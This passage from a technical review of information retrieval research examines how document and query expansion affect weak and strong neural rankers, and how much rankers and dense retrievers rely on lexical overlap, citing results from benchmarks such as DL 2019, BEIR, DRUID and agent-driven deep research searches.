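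The drop in a passage's own score matters when a collection mixes expanded and unexpanded text. Doc2Query-- could create such a mixture, since its filter may leave some passages with no added queries. A neural ranker like T5-large might then favor those passages merely because they weren't expanded.

### Stronger rankers gain less from expansion

Weller and colleagues measured ranking quality directly. For each query, they took BM25's top 100 passages, had GPT-3.5-turbo write five queries for each passage, and reranked the expanded passages. The study covered 24 ranking models and 12 datasets, but only some models ran on every dataset. This table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for some of the rankers.

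| Ranker | Family | DL 2019, original | Change | FiQA, original | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | dense | 38.4 | +3.1 | 14.4 | +1.7 |
| Contriever | dense | 49.0 | +4.0 | 21.3 | +1.6 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | dense | 62.3 | −0.2 | 29.6 | +0.6 |
| E5-large | dense | 70.1 | −1.7 | 38.6 | −2.7 |
| SPLADEv2 | learned sparse | 70.1 | −3.7 | 33.4 | −0.2 |
| ColBERTv2 | late interaction | 71.8 | −2.8 | 33.8 | −0.3 |
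| MonoT5-3B | cross-encoder | 71.7 | −2.0 | 45.9 | −3.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | cross-encoder | 73.6 | −5.4 | 41.2 | −4.9 |

The added queries raised the scores of weak rankers and lowered those of strong rankers in every family. On DL 2019, all 18 neural rankers that scored above 65 on the original passages got worse, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. Among those 18, the starting score doesn't predict the loss very well. For example, MonoT5-small started at 66.6 and lost 2.8 points, while MonoT5-large started at 72.2 and lost 1.8.

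These losses are small compared with the probe scores. MonoT5-base's ranking quality fell by only 1.4 points, although for T5-base, the same kind of model, the expanded passage clearly lost in more than half of the pairs in the first table. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different generated queries, but it fits the idea that most passages' scores fall together.

MonoT5-3B lost between 2.0 and 2.5 points on DL 2019 whether the queries came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2, so the result isn't specific to GPT-3.5-turbo. The ranker's size doesn't explain it either. Larger MonoT5 models tended to benefit less from expansion than smaller ones, but expansion affected E5 models of all sizes about equally. Weller and colleagues note that the E5 models also rank about equally well, whereas the MonoT5 models differ by as much as 21 points on ArguAna.

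They found an exception for very long queries, where expansion helped most models. This exception applies mainly to changes to the query, which often replaced a long text with a short one that resembled the rankers' training data. Adding generated queries to the documents still hurt MonoT5-3B on all three long-query datasets, by 1.8 to 8.5 points, though it helped several dense retrievers on ArguAna, including E5-large, which gained 3.2 points.

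### What might cause the losses?

Strange-looking text could explain part of the original result. T5's generated queries are often fragments without capitals or punctuation, and several in a row don't look much like ordinary prose. The rankers that scored expanded passages lower were also sensitive to other damage to the text. When MacAvaney and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence of the DL 2019 passages, the pairwise score was −0.76 for T5-large and ColBERT and −0.40 for ANCE, but only −0.06 for SBERT.

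Added queries can harm rankings even when they are grammatical. In Weller and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 wrote complete questions, such as "What does the Whale Shark feed on?", and strong rankers still did worse. A paragraph followed by five well-formed questions is still an unusual passage, and the researchers didn't train any ranker on expanded text. They acknowledge that such training might reduce the harm. This is plausible because a dense retriever that Salamat and colleagues had earlier trained on generated queries alone worked nearly as well as one trained on full passages.

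**Dilution of a single vector** is another possible cause. A dense retriever has to represent the passage and the added queries in one vector, so each query leaves less room for the original content. Results on Quora fit this explanation well. Its documents are questions of about 12 words, which five generated queries outweigh. DPR lost 6.2 points there and the fine-tuned Contriever 3.7, while the cross-encoder MonoT5-3B lost nothing. On WikiQA, however, where documents average 25 words, DPR gained 5.4 points.

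Dilution in this sense can't explain the drop in ColBERT's score. ColBERT keeps a vector for every word piece and adds up the best match for each piece of the query. Appending text only adds candidates for each match, so the score couldn't fall if the vectors of the original words stayed the same. The drop therefore implies that the added queries changed those vectors through their context, unless the model cut off the end of some longer passages. Something similar may happen in cross-encoders, which also let every word affect the representation of every other word.

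The added queries may also be redundant. About two thirds of their content words already occur in the passage, and a neural ranker can often connect different wordings without them. This would explain why strong rankers gain little from the queries, but not why their scores drop. Repetition itself may hurt dense retrievers somewhat. In Thakur and colleagues' test, several usually scored a text lower after the researchers joined it to copies of itself.

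The position of the added queries matters less than one might expect from Tamber and Lin's results. They found that an inserted query affected MonoT5 much less at the end of a passage than at the start, which suggests that appended queries are in the wrong place to help. But Weller and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion whether they appended the generated text, put it first or used it in place of the original.

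SBERT's scores suggest that training for relevance is responsible. This neural network was never trained to rank passages for queries, and it scored the expanded passages higher. However, its training data include pairs of duplicate questions from Quora, so it learned to give similar questions similar vectors. That alone could make it give higher scores to passages with questions attached. Scores from Word Mover's Distance, which has no such training, also rose, but the method ignores context and word order, so it couldn't detect that the text looked odd.

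Two versions of Contriever allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same architecture. The original, which learned from text without relevance labels, gained 4.0 points on DL 2019, while the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO lost 0.2. Fine-tuning also raised the starting score by 13 points, so the difference could come from training on ordinary passages or from already ranking well. DPR is a counterexample to the simplest version of the training explanation, because it learned to match questions with passages that answer them, yet it gained 3.1 points.

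Finally, some of the added text is wrong or irrelevant. Weller and colleagues examined 30 cases from three datasets in which expanding both the query and the documents had hurt the ranking. In two, the result counted as bad was relevant, but nobody had judged it. They attributed the other 28 to irrelevant terms that obscured the original content or misleading terms that made a bad document look relevant. For example, the expansion of a query about using bitcoins as collateral included "Home Equity Line of Credit", which caused a document about home loans to be ranked higher.

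This last cause also applies to BM25, but BM25 has more to gain from the added queries, because even a noisy set can supply a missing word that it needs. A strong neural ranker may already give the right passage a high score, so the noise hurts it more than the new words help. This would produce the pattern Weller and colleagues found. Strange format, changed context and redundancy would also contribute, and no experiment so far has separated the effects of these causes.

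### Adding one keyword at a time

A simple way to use expansion without exposing a strong reranker to it is to have BM25 search the expanded passages and the reranker score the original text of the passages BM25 retrieves. *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking with Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2021) reports that the benefits of document expansion and MonoT5 reranking are cumulative.

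In *Can Query Expansion Improve Generalization of Strong Cross-Encoder Rankers?*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied whether a strong ranker can also benefit from query expansion, which adds text to the searcher's query instead of to the passages. The usual methods lowered scores here too. On DL 2019, RankT5 scored 0.737 nDCG@10 with the original queries, 0.690 with keywords from a language model added, and 0.572 with a whole generated passage added.

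Their own method changes the query as little as possible:

1. A language model writes short documents that answer the query and extracts keywords from them. It does this three times, producing 30 keywords.
2. The system keeps the three keywords that come up most often, since an odd suggestion is unlikely to recur.
3. It adds each keyword to the query separately, so the cross-encoder ranks the passages three times.
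4. It combines the three rankings, giving more weight to those that keep the original top passage near the top, and then mixes in the ranking for the unexpanded query.

| Ranker | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | BEIR average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankT5, original queries | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.508 |
| RankT5, new method | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.514 |
| MonoT5, original queries | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.470 |
| MonoT5, new method | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.476 |

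The small but consistent gains show that expansion doesn't have to hurt a strong cross-encoder. Adding all three keywords to the query at once made RankT5 perform worse than adding none, so how the keywords are added matters as well as their quality.

The keywords may not account for all of the improvement, because combining several rankings often improves results by averaging out their errors. Li and colleagues didn't test this by combining rankings from, say, slightly reworded queries with no new information. Keyword quality does seem to have some effect, since an older method of choosing keywords reached only 0.741 on DL 2019 when its rankings were combined in the same way. They also didn't test document expansion, so it's unknown whether adding one generated query at a time would help a cross-encoder in the same way.

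A larger comparison supports the general pattern for query expansion. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu et al., 2026) compared ten reformulation methods on nine datasets with identical settings. Methods that improved results with BM25 often helped less, or made results worse, with the learned sparse model SPLADE and the dense retriever BGE.

### Keeping the queries in a separate index

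Doc2Query++ applies a similar idea to document expansion for dense retrievers. Kuo and colleagues first automatically group the sentences of a collection into topics. For each document, they give a language model the document's topics and ten selected keywords and ask for queries that together cover all the topics. The model writes 30 queries per document.

The system then turns the document and each of its queries into separate vectors and stores them in two indexes. When someone searches for *Q*, it compares *Q* with both. A document's query score is the similarity between *Q* and the closest of that document's generated queries:

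$$S_q(d)=\max_j\; \text{sim}(Q, q_{d,j})$$

If none of the document's queries is among the 1,000 closest in the whole collection, this score is zero. The final score mixes it with *S_t*(*d*), the similarity between *Q* and the document's own text:

$$S(d)=(1-\alpha)\,S_t(d)+\alpha\,S_q(d)$$

Kuo and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the two equally. A poor query no longer changes the document's vector, and it can do harm only if it resembles what someone searches for. They tested the method with fine-tuned Contriever and measured nDCG@10.

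| Dataset | Original text only | Queries appended | Separate indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (health) | 0.331 | 0.332 | 0.361 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.173 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.332 | 0.322 | 0.369 |
| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 0.330 | 0.352 | 0.361 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.729 |

Separate indexes did best on every dataset, with an average gain of 0.039 over the original text. Appending did little damage in these results, although Kuo and colleagues present separate indexes as a remedy for that damage. Appending helped on two datasets, made almost no difference on two and lowered the score by 0.010 on FiQA. It also reduced recall in the top 100 on SciFact from 0.947 to 0.917.

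The quality of the queries accounts for part of the improvement. With two indexes but queries from the older T5 model, the average over the five datasets was 0.370, compared with 0.359 for the text alone and 0.399 for Doc2Query++. The original text is also still needed, since raising α to 1, so that only the generated queries counted, made results worse.

This design also creates a new risk, because the index stores every generated query as a separate short text. If the model generates *why do leaves change color in fall* for both the chlorophyll passage and the photo passage, each gets a query copy whose vector is nearly identical to the searcher's. Both passages then have about the highest possible query score, and only their text scores can differ. Taking the maximum makes this worse, since one misleading query is enough to give a passage a high query score, even if the other 29 fit poorly.

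### Newer embedding models

Studies from 2026 test similar additions with current dense retrievers, usually called embedding models. In *Upgrade the Retriever First*, Mangla (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter language model write a title, a summary, keywords and two or three questions for each section of a document, and put them before the section's text. Mangla compared these sections with the same sections preceded only by their headings, which can be added without a model. On 951 questions about research papers, the model-written additions changed the share of evidence found by the following amounts, in percentage points:

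| Retriever | Change |
|---|---|
| BM25 | +8.7 |
| BM25 combined with an older embedding model | +5.5 |
| The same combination, followed by a reranker | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | +1.5 |

The gain nearly disappears with the two strongest systems but doesn't become a loss. For Qwen3-Embedding, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.0 to +3.9, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

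An exploratory analysis supports the redundancy explanation. For 20% of the questions, the generated text supplied a word from the question that the relevant section and its headings lacked. BM25 gained 24.4 points on these questions, but only 3.2 on questions whose missing words the generated text didn't supply. Two older embedding models gained less than a point overall, presumably because they could already match many questions to sections that were worded differently.

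*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found the opposite relation between model strength and harm. Adding generated context in front of passages didn't improve results even for its high-capacity embedding models, and it hurt weaker ones more. The paper attributes this to dilution, since a small model's vector has little room for both the context and the passage. Its collections each covered a specialized domain, where the original text may already have contained the words people search for. Weak retrievers therefore don't always benefit from added text, and the outcome depends on whether the text supplies something they lack.

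In *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) replaced documents with rewritten versions instead of appending queries. In their tests on program code, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote each snippet, for instance by adding comments in plain English. They also trained a smaller language model to rewrite documents to suit a particular retriever. This model generated several rewrites of a document and received a reward for those that improved the rankings, both for queries the document should match and for queries it shouldn't. The table gives nDCG@5, multiplied by 100.

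| Retriever | Original code | Change with GPT-5.4-mini | Change with trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 15.2 | +22.7 | +43.0 |
| Jina-ColBERT-V2 | 58.9 | +9.8 | +15.0 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 68.6 | +2.2 | +9.6 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 77.7 | −1.9 | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 79.0 | +0.8 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 83.4 | −2.1 | +1.2 |

With GPT-5.4-mini's rewrites, the two larger embedding models lost about two points each, much as strong rankers did in Weller and colleagues' study. With the trained rewriter, every retriever gained, but the stronger ones gained less, partly because a retriever that already scores 83 has little room to improve. The training accounts for only part of the difference between the last two columns, since the smaller rewriting model's rewrites were already better than GPT-5.4-mini's before training. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B,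 the smaller model's rewrites lowered the score by 0.5 points before training and raised it by 1.2 afterward.

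## How much do rankers depend on word overlap in ordinary passages?

A ranker could handle unusual texts like query copies and inserted queries badly and still judge ordinary passages well, so researchers also test rankers on passages that people wrote for readers, or on small variations of them.

### Pairs with equal word counts or equal grades

One group of MacAvaney and colleagues' probes uses unaltered passages that assessors had already judged for the same query. Each probe pairs passages that match on one property and differ on another. In one probe, both passages contain each query word equally often, but one has a higher relevance grade. In another, both have the same grade, but one contains at least one query word more often and none less often. A third pairs passages with equal query word counts but different lengths, so query words make up a larger share of the shorter passage.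 The table gives pairwise preference scores for DL 2019.

| Ranker | Equal counts, higher grade | Equal grade, more query words | Equal counts, larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −0.03 | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| SBERT | +0.25 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| EPIC | +0.27 | +0.48 | +0.17 |
| BERT cross-encoder | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.11 |
| T5-base | +0.43 | +0.38 | +0.04 |
| T5-large | +0.53 | +0.42 | +0.06 |
| ColBERT | +0.47 | +0.39 | +0.03 |
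| ANCE | +0.45 | +0.35 | +0.04 |

When two passages have the same number of matches, BM25 can rank them only by length, and its scores don't separate the grades. T5-large scored the better passage clearly higher in at least 53% of the pairs, so it must have used something other than the number of matches. On ANTIQUE, T5-large's score was +0.46 and BM25's was −0.07.

All the neural rankers also preferred passages with more query words when the grades were equal. That preference isn't necessarily a shortcut, because four grades are a coarse measure of relevance. Grade 0 alone covers more than half of the judged passages, and some of them are surely closer to the query than others. Between two passages of the same grade, the one with more query words may well be slightly more relevant. None of these probes pairs a more relevant passage with a less relevant one that has more query words, as the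 comparison between the chlorophyll and photo passages does. They show that neural rankers use both word counts and other evidence, but not which they rely on more when the two conflict.

The last column is surprising given the results on near-copies. BM25 strongly prefers the shorter passage when the query-word counts are equal, but most of the neural rankers show little preference. In ordinary passages, these rankers seem to respond to how often the query words occur rather than to their share of the text.

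An earlier paper, *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (Padigela, Zamani and Croft, 2019), also found that a BERT cross-encoder relied less on repeated query words than BM25 did. Ignoring very common words, query words made up an average of 20% of the words in BM25's top ten passages and 14.7% in the cross-encoder's, and BM25's share was higher for 96% of the queries. For the query *what is the nationality*, BM25's top result was a list of other people's searches, such as "is african american a nationality", while the cross-encoder's top result defined nationality.

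Both rankers did worse on queries whose top results contained a larger share of query words. BM25's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.29 when the share was below 10% to 0.19 when it was at least 25%, and the cross-encoder's fell from 0.48 to 0.40. Padigela and colleagues conclude that BM25's bias toward repetition hurts it. But query length could explain some of the decline. Longer queries have more words to match, which probably raises the share, and both rankers also did worse on them.

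### Neural rankers can also match too little

A ranker can also give too little weight to the query's words and, for example, return passages about a related species when someone searches for a particular bacterium.

Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, developed a measure that can detect errors in both directions. It uses the Robertson–Spärck Jones weight, which is high for a word that is common in relevant passages and rare elsewhere:

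$$\text{RSJ}_t=\log\frac{p(t\mid R)\,\bigl(1-p(t\mid \bar R)\bigr)}{\bigl(1-p(t\mid R)\bigr)\,p(t\mid \bar R)}$$

Here *p*(*t*|*R*) is the probability that a relevant passage contains the word *t*, and *p*(*t*|*R̄*) is the probability that any other passage does. The researchers calculated the weight twice, once with the passages that assessors judged relevant as *R* and once with a retriever's top 100 results as *R*. The retriever's weight minus the assessors' weight is positive if the retriever returns passages with that word too often and negative if it returns them too rarely.

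Suppose 80% of the relevant passages and 1% of the others contain a certain word. With natural logarithms, its weight is log(4 × 99), or about 6.0. If only half of a retriever's top 100 passages contain the word, the retriever's weight is log(1 × 99), or about 4.6. The difference is −1.4, so the retriever gives the word too little weight.

For the query *does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia*, the term *legionella* had a weight of 14.85 based on the assessors' judgments. Its weight was 15.08 based on BM25's results, 13.65 for ColBERT, 13.42 for the learned sparse model SPLADE, and only 10.63 for a basic dense retriever.

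This query came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, which use the same passages as the models' training data. Even there, all the neural models did worse on words that occurred in fewer than ten of the more than 500,000 training queries. Formal and colleagues then compared the retrievers' nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality, on 37 queries with an important word this rare and 55 queries with an important word that was more common in training. BM25 scored 0.10 higher on the queries with rare words. SPLADE scored 0.11 lower, the basic dense retriever 0.27 lower and ColBERT 0.38 lower, while the dense retriever TAS-B scored about the same. The two groups contain different queries, so some of the difference may have other causes. But rare words usually make a search easier for BM25, and the neural models mostly didn't benefit from them.

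The models' errors changed on medical and financial texts. Averaged over all query words, the two dense retrievers underestimated importance by 0.17 and 0.38, more than on the familiar passages. ColBERT and SPLADE overestimated it by 0.18 and 0.30, and BM25 by 0.83. All the neural models underestimated the importance of words that were much more common in the new collection than in MS MARCO, apparently because they relied on how important those words had been in their training data.

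These models are several years old, but the problem persists. In January 2026, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* still listed rare names and serial numbers as weaknesses of retrievers that use one vector per passage. When a question asks for a place, such a retriever may return a passage about a place, but the wrong one.

### Four preferences of dense retrievers

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* tested more directly which features of a text raise its score. The researchers used a dataset of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as triples, such as *Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich*. They turned each fact into a question about the first item (*Where was Albert Einstein educated?*), and the last item became the answer. For 250 such questions, exactly one sentence in the article contained both items. The researchers could then build pairs of documents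 around this evidence sentence and change one feature at a time:

- **Literal matching:** The document gives a name in the same form as the query or in a different form. For the query *When was Seyhun born?*, one version begins with "Seyhun" and the other with "Houshang Seyhoun".
- **Repetition:** Two further sentences from the article follow the evidence. In one version they mention the person or thing the question is about, and in the other they don't.
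- **Position:** The evidence sentence comes at the start of the document or at the end.
- **Brevity:** The evidence sentence stands alone or is followed by the rest of the article, as in the comparison mentioned earlier.

Both documents in every pair contain the answer, but the dense retrievers tended to prefer identical names, repeated mentions, early evidence and shorter text.

The study measures each preference with a paired *t*-statistic, which is the average difference between the two scores divided by its standard error. A large value means the difference is consistent across pairs, but doesn't show how many places a document would move in a ranking. With 250 pairs, a *t* of about 16 corresponds to an average difference of one standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the retriever prefers the same version in about five of six pairs.

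When the query and one document used the shortest form of the name and the other document used the longest, *t* ranged from 13.3 to 17.2 across six dense retrievers. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the tests of all four preferences, which makes them easier to compare. It used 200 pairs per preference and six retrievers, five dense ones and ColBERTv2. The average size of *t* was 15.6 for brevity, 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition. The overall average was 8.7, which implies about 8.9 for literal matching.

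Brevity therefore had a larger effect than either of the preferences that involve the query's words. A small sample of real errors supports this. *Collapse* examined 60 retrieval failures and found that long documents were a problem in 33, literal matching in 11 and repetition in 6. Some failures had more than one problem.

This seems to contradict MacAvaney and colleagues, who found almost no preference for shorter passages in the neural rankers they tested. The difference may come from what the extra text is about. MS MARCO passages are all fairly short, and the extra words in the longer ones are often on the same subject. In the brevity test, the added sentences never mention the person or thing the question is about, so they can pull a document's vector away from the query.

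Also, the preferences for matching names and repeated mentions may not be errors. A document that spells a name as the query does is a slightly safer choice than one with a different spelling, which might refer to someone else. A document that keeps mentioning the subject of the question may be more useful to the reader. These tests show that wording affects the score when the answer is the same, but that isn't enough to show that rankers use a lexical shortcut.

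### When the preferences compete with an answer

Another test in the same study does set these features against relevance. For the query *Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?*, one document repeats the game's title twice and then says the game received mixed reviews. The other contains the sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, but the researchers put the same four sentences about an unrelated subject before and after it.

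| Retriever | Family | Preferred the document with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, without fine-tuning | dense | 0.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | dense | 0.8% |
| DRAGON+ | dense | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | dense | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | late interaction | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | dense, 8 billion parameters | 8.0% |

With 250 pairs, 0.4% is one correct choice. On the DL 2019 scale, the document with the answer would probably get grade 2, because the answer is hidden among other material, and the document about reviews would probably get grade 1. So the retrievers almost always made the wrong choice.

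This is about as hard as such a test can be, though. Eight of the nine sentences in the better document have nothing to do with the query, and the worse document is short, repeats the name and puts it first. A retriever that represents a document's main topic would also prefer the worse document, even if it ignored exact wording. The result shows that these retrievers don't reliably recognize an answer, but not how much of the failure comes from word overlap.

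The researchers also added a false answer to the document that lacked an answer, such as naming Electronic Arts as the game's publisher. Five of six dense retrievers then ranked the false document higher every time, and the sixth ranked the true one higher in only 1.2% of cases. These errors matter when a system passes retrieved text to a language model. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly with the true evidence, but it did worse with the false document than with no document.

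### Can rewriting the query help?

Many search systems use a language model to rewrite a query before searching. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this weakens the four preferences. In one method, the model rewords the query. In another, HyDE, it writes an imaginary passage that answers the query, and the system searches with that passage instead. Query2Doc adds the imaginary passage to the original query.

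Simple rewording appeared to work best, cutting the average *t* by 54%, from 8.7 to 4.0, compared with 20% for HyDE and 30% for Query2Doc. But rewording hardly helped when the preferences competed with an answer, as in the video game example. The dense retriever COCO-DR chose the document with the answer in 2.0% of cases with the original query, 3.6% after rewording and 20.0% with HyDE.

The *t*-statistic helps explain the conflict. It divides the average difference by its standard error, so it also falls when the scores become noisier, even if the retriever still favors the same features. Goyal and colleagues checked this by correlating the scores with each feature. The correlation with word overlap had an average size of 0.43 for the original queries. Rewording raised it by 7%, while HyDE lowered it by 20% and Query2Doc by 36%. Rewording also made the scores depend much more on the answer's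 position, even though the *t*-statistic for position had fallen.

HyDE's gain in the harder test may have another cause. If the language model has learned that Ubisoft published the game, the imaginary passage will probably name Ubisoft, so the new query will share that word with the document that has the answer. The retriever itself may be as easily misled as before. The best variant reached 26%, but the researchers had first trained its language model on the article from which they built the documents, which a normal search system couldn't do.

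### When the right passage shares fewer words

The experiments so far used either existing judgments or documents built for the purpose. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, instead asked whether rerankers fail on those natural examples in which the right passage happens to match the query poorly. They tested six rerankers on three datasets:

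- **NQ** has 3,759 real search questions, each with passages from one Wikipedia page, 16 on average.
- **LitQA2** has 124 questions about biology papers, with an average of 145 passages each.
- **DRUID** has 875 claims that fact-checkers had examined, each with two to five passages from the web. A passage is correct, or "gold", if it contains enough information to show whether the claim is true or false.

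To measure how well the right passage matches, the researchers subtract the best BM25 score among the wrong passages from the best BM25 score among the gold ones:

$$D_{\text{BM25}}=\max_{\text{gold}}\text{BM25}(q,p)-\max_{\text{not gold}}\text{BM25}(q,p)$$

In the running example, the chlorophyll passage is gold and scores 0, while the photo passage scores 33 and the museum passage 0, so *D* = 0 − 33 = −33. A negative value means a wrong passage matches the query's words better than any gold passage does. If the candidates also included a second gold passage that used the query's words and scored 36, *D* would be 36 − 33 = +3.

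The BGE reranker, which is built on Google's language model Gemma, did far worse on questions where *D* was below −0.5. Its precision at 1 was 0.31 on those questions in NQ and 0.85 on the rest. On LitQA2 the figures were 0.47 and 0.92, and on DRUID 0.24 and 0.85. Questions with *D* below −0.5 made up 32% of NQ, 31% of LitQA2 and 20% of DRUID.

The next table gives precision at 1 for all the rerankers. The fourth column is each reranker's agreement with the gold labels on DRUID minus its agreement with BM25. A negative number means the reranker's top choice matched BM25's more often than it was correct.

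| Reranker | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, gold minus BM25 | DRUID, *D* below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | −0.21 | 0.10 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 | −0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
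| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 | – | 0.00 |

On NQ, every reranker beat BM25. On DRUID, the best was only 0.07 ahead, and all six agreed more closely with BM25 than with the gold labels. (The GPT models' low scores on LitQA2 probably reflect the number of passages, which was too large for them to rank at once.)

BM25 scores zero in the last column by definition, because a negative *D* means that it ranked a wrong passage first. The rerankers' scores in that column can be compared with random guessing, which would be right at least 20% of the time, since each claim has at most five passages and at least one is gold. Cohere and both Jina models did worse than that, so they evidently favored wrong passages rather than just failing to distinguish them from gold ones.

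A passage with a low BM25 score may be hard to recognize as relevant because it shares few words with the query or because it lacks context. For example, a paragraph from the middle of a page often doesn't name its subject. Adding the page's title to each passage raised Cohere's precision on NQ from 0.65 to 0.77 and Jina turbo's from 0.56 to 0.69. But a title supplies both context and query words, so the gain doesn't show which was missing. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to reword the passages so that only the overlap changes.

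DRUID has two further complications. It used the Cohere reranker to select its passages, so even the wrong ones had already scored fairly high with a neural ranker. That probably made the test hardest for Cohere, which has the lowest score in the last column. The queries were also bare claims, with no instruction to check them. One claim was that WikiLeaks published a list of people with secret money in Swiss banks. A passage that refers to such a list closely resembles the claim but doesn't help to verify it.

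When Hagström and colleagues changed the query to a question about whether the claim was accurate and included who had made it, GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and its output matched the gold labels slightly more closely than it matched BM25. GPT-4o mini's precision rose from 0.72 to 0.79, but Cohere's rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. At least for the GPT models, the original query's lack of clarity about the task caused part of the apparent reliance on word overlap.

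### LLM rerankers don't simply reproduce BM25

If rerankers mainly counted words, they would put passages in nearly the same order as BM25. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, tested this on 345 groups of eight news articles. An editor had chosen the articles in each group for a summary, and the first sentence of the summary served as the query. Arat and Sefer had three language models rank each group and compared the orders with BM25's using Kendall's tau, the share of article pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

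| Model | Kendall's tau with BM25 | Query words covered by top three, compared with BM25 | Compared with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | −9.0 points | +5.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | −5.7 points | +8.9 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | −5.0 points | +9.6 points |

A tau of 0.41 means GPT-5-mini and BM25 agreed on about 70% of the pairs, and 0.19 means Llama and BM25 agreed on about 60%. Chance agreement would be 50%. The models' top three articles contained fewer of the query's words than BM25's top three, but more than three random articles would.

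These models do more than match words, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they rank better than BM25, because all eight articles are on the topic and nobody judged which were most relevant. Llama's low agreement could mean that it captures the articles' meaning better or that it ranks them more erratically. Arat and Sefer also ran a test with relevance judgments, in which the MiniLM cross-encoder and GPT-5.4-mini both ranked well. On average, their top three had only a little more than one passage in common, so two good rankers can pick quite different passages.

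The results fit those of Hagström and colleagues better than they seem to. On NQ, GPT-4o's top choice matched BM25's only about 45% of the time. On DRUID the two matched 83% of the time, but the models there chose from very few passages, all of which a reranker had already selected.

Whether a reranker improves on BM25 also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) reranked BM25's results for 1,656 queries about *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba. A small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.593 to 0.541, while one based on a large language model raised it to 0.707. The queries were condensed biological statements, in which exact terms matter a great deal. The paper concludes that a reranker helps only if it preserves the evidence from those terms.

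More capable models might depend less on overlap, but the evidence is limited. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) compared nine dense retrievers on searches for classical Arabic poems. On one dataset, the better the retriever, the less well changes in word overlap predicted its success (a correlation of −0.73). The paper found no such relation on a second dataset.

### Queries written by search agents

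People increasingly leave searching to agents, which are language models that run many searches before answering a question. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, tested two agents on 830 hard questions with different retrievers. The agents often wrote queries full of keywords and quotation marks. To find a football match, one agent searched for the exact attendance figure, "61,880", plus the words *football attendance*. The table gives the share of questions each agent answered correctly when it searched a collection of 2.8 million passages. In the last column, a language model first rewrote the agent's queries as ordinary questions, using the agent's latest reasoning to infer what it was searching for.

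| Retriever | Family | GLM-4.7-Flash | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b, queries as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 0.445 | 0.572 | 0.557 |
| SPLADE-v3 | learned sparse | 0.466 | 0.516 | 0.557 |
| ColBERTv2 | late interaction | 0.464 | 0.521 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | dense | 0.357 | 0.417 | 0.459 |
| RepLLaMA | dense | 0.331 | 0.406 | not tested |

BM25 was the best retriever with gpt-oss-20b and close to the best with GLM-4.7-Flash. Both dense retrievers did much worse, although they are far larger than SPLADE and ColBERT. When the queries were phrased as questions, SPLADE caught up with BM25 and Qwen3-Embed improved too. So BM25's advantage came partly from the form of the original queries, which didn't resemble the questions neural retrievers are usually trained on.

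Term overlap is good evidence in searches like these. A passage that contains the exact attendance figure is very likely to be about the right match, and a retriever that treats 61,880 as similar to 61,700 loses the most useful clue. But word matching alone wasn't the best method. When the cross-encoder monoT5 reordered BM25's top 50 passages, gpt-oss-20b answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, up from 57.2% with BM25 alone.

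An earlier evaluation on the same questions found that dense retrievers beat BM25. Meng and colleagues attribute this mostly to BM25's settings. The evaluation used full web pages, which vary greatly in length, but set *b* to 0.4, which penalizes length only weakly. With these settings, Meng and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 0.259 for BM25. With *b* = 1 and a much larger *k*₁, accuracy rose to 0.506, slightly above ColBERTv2's 0.481. They chose these values on the test questions themselves, so the 0.506 is somewhat inflated.

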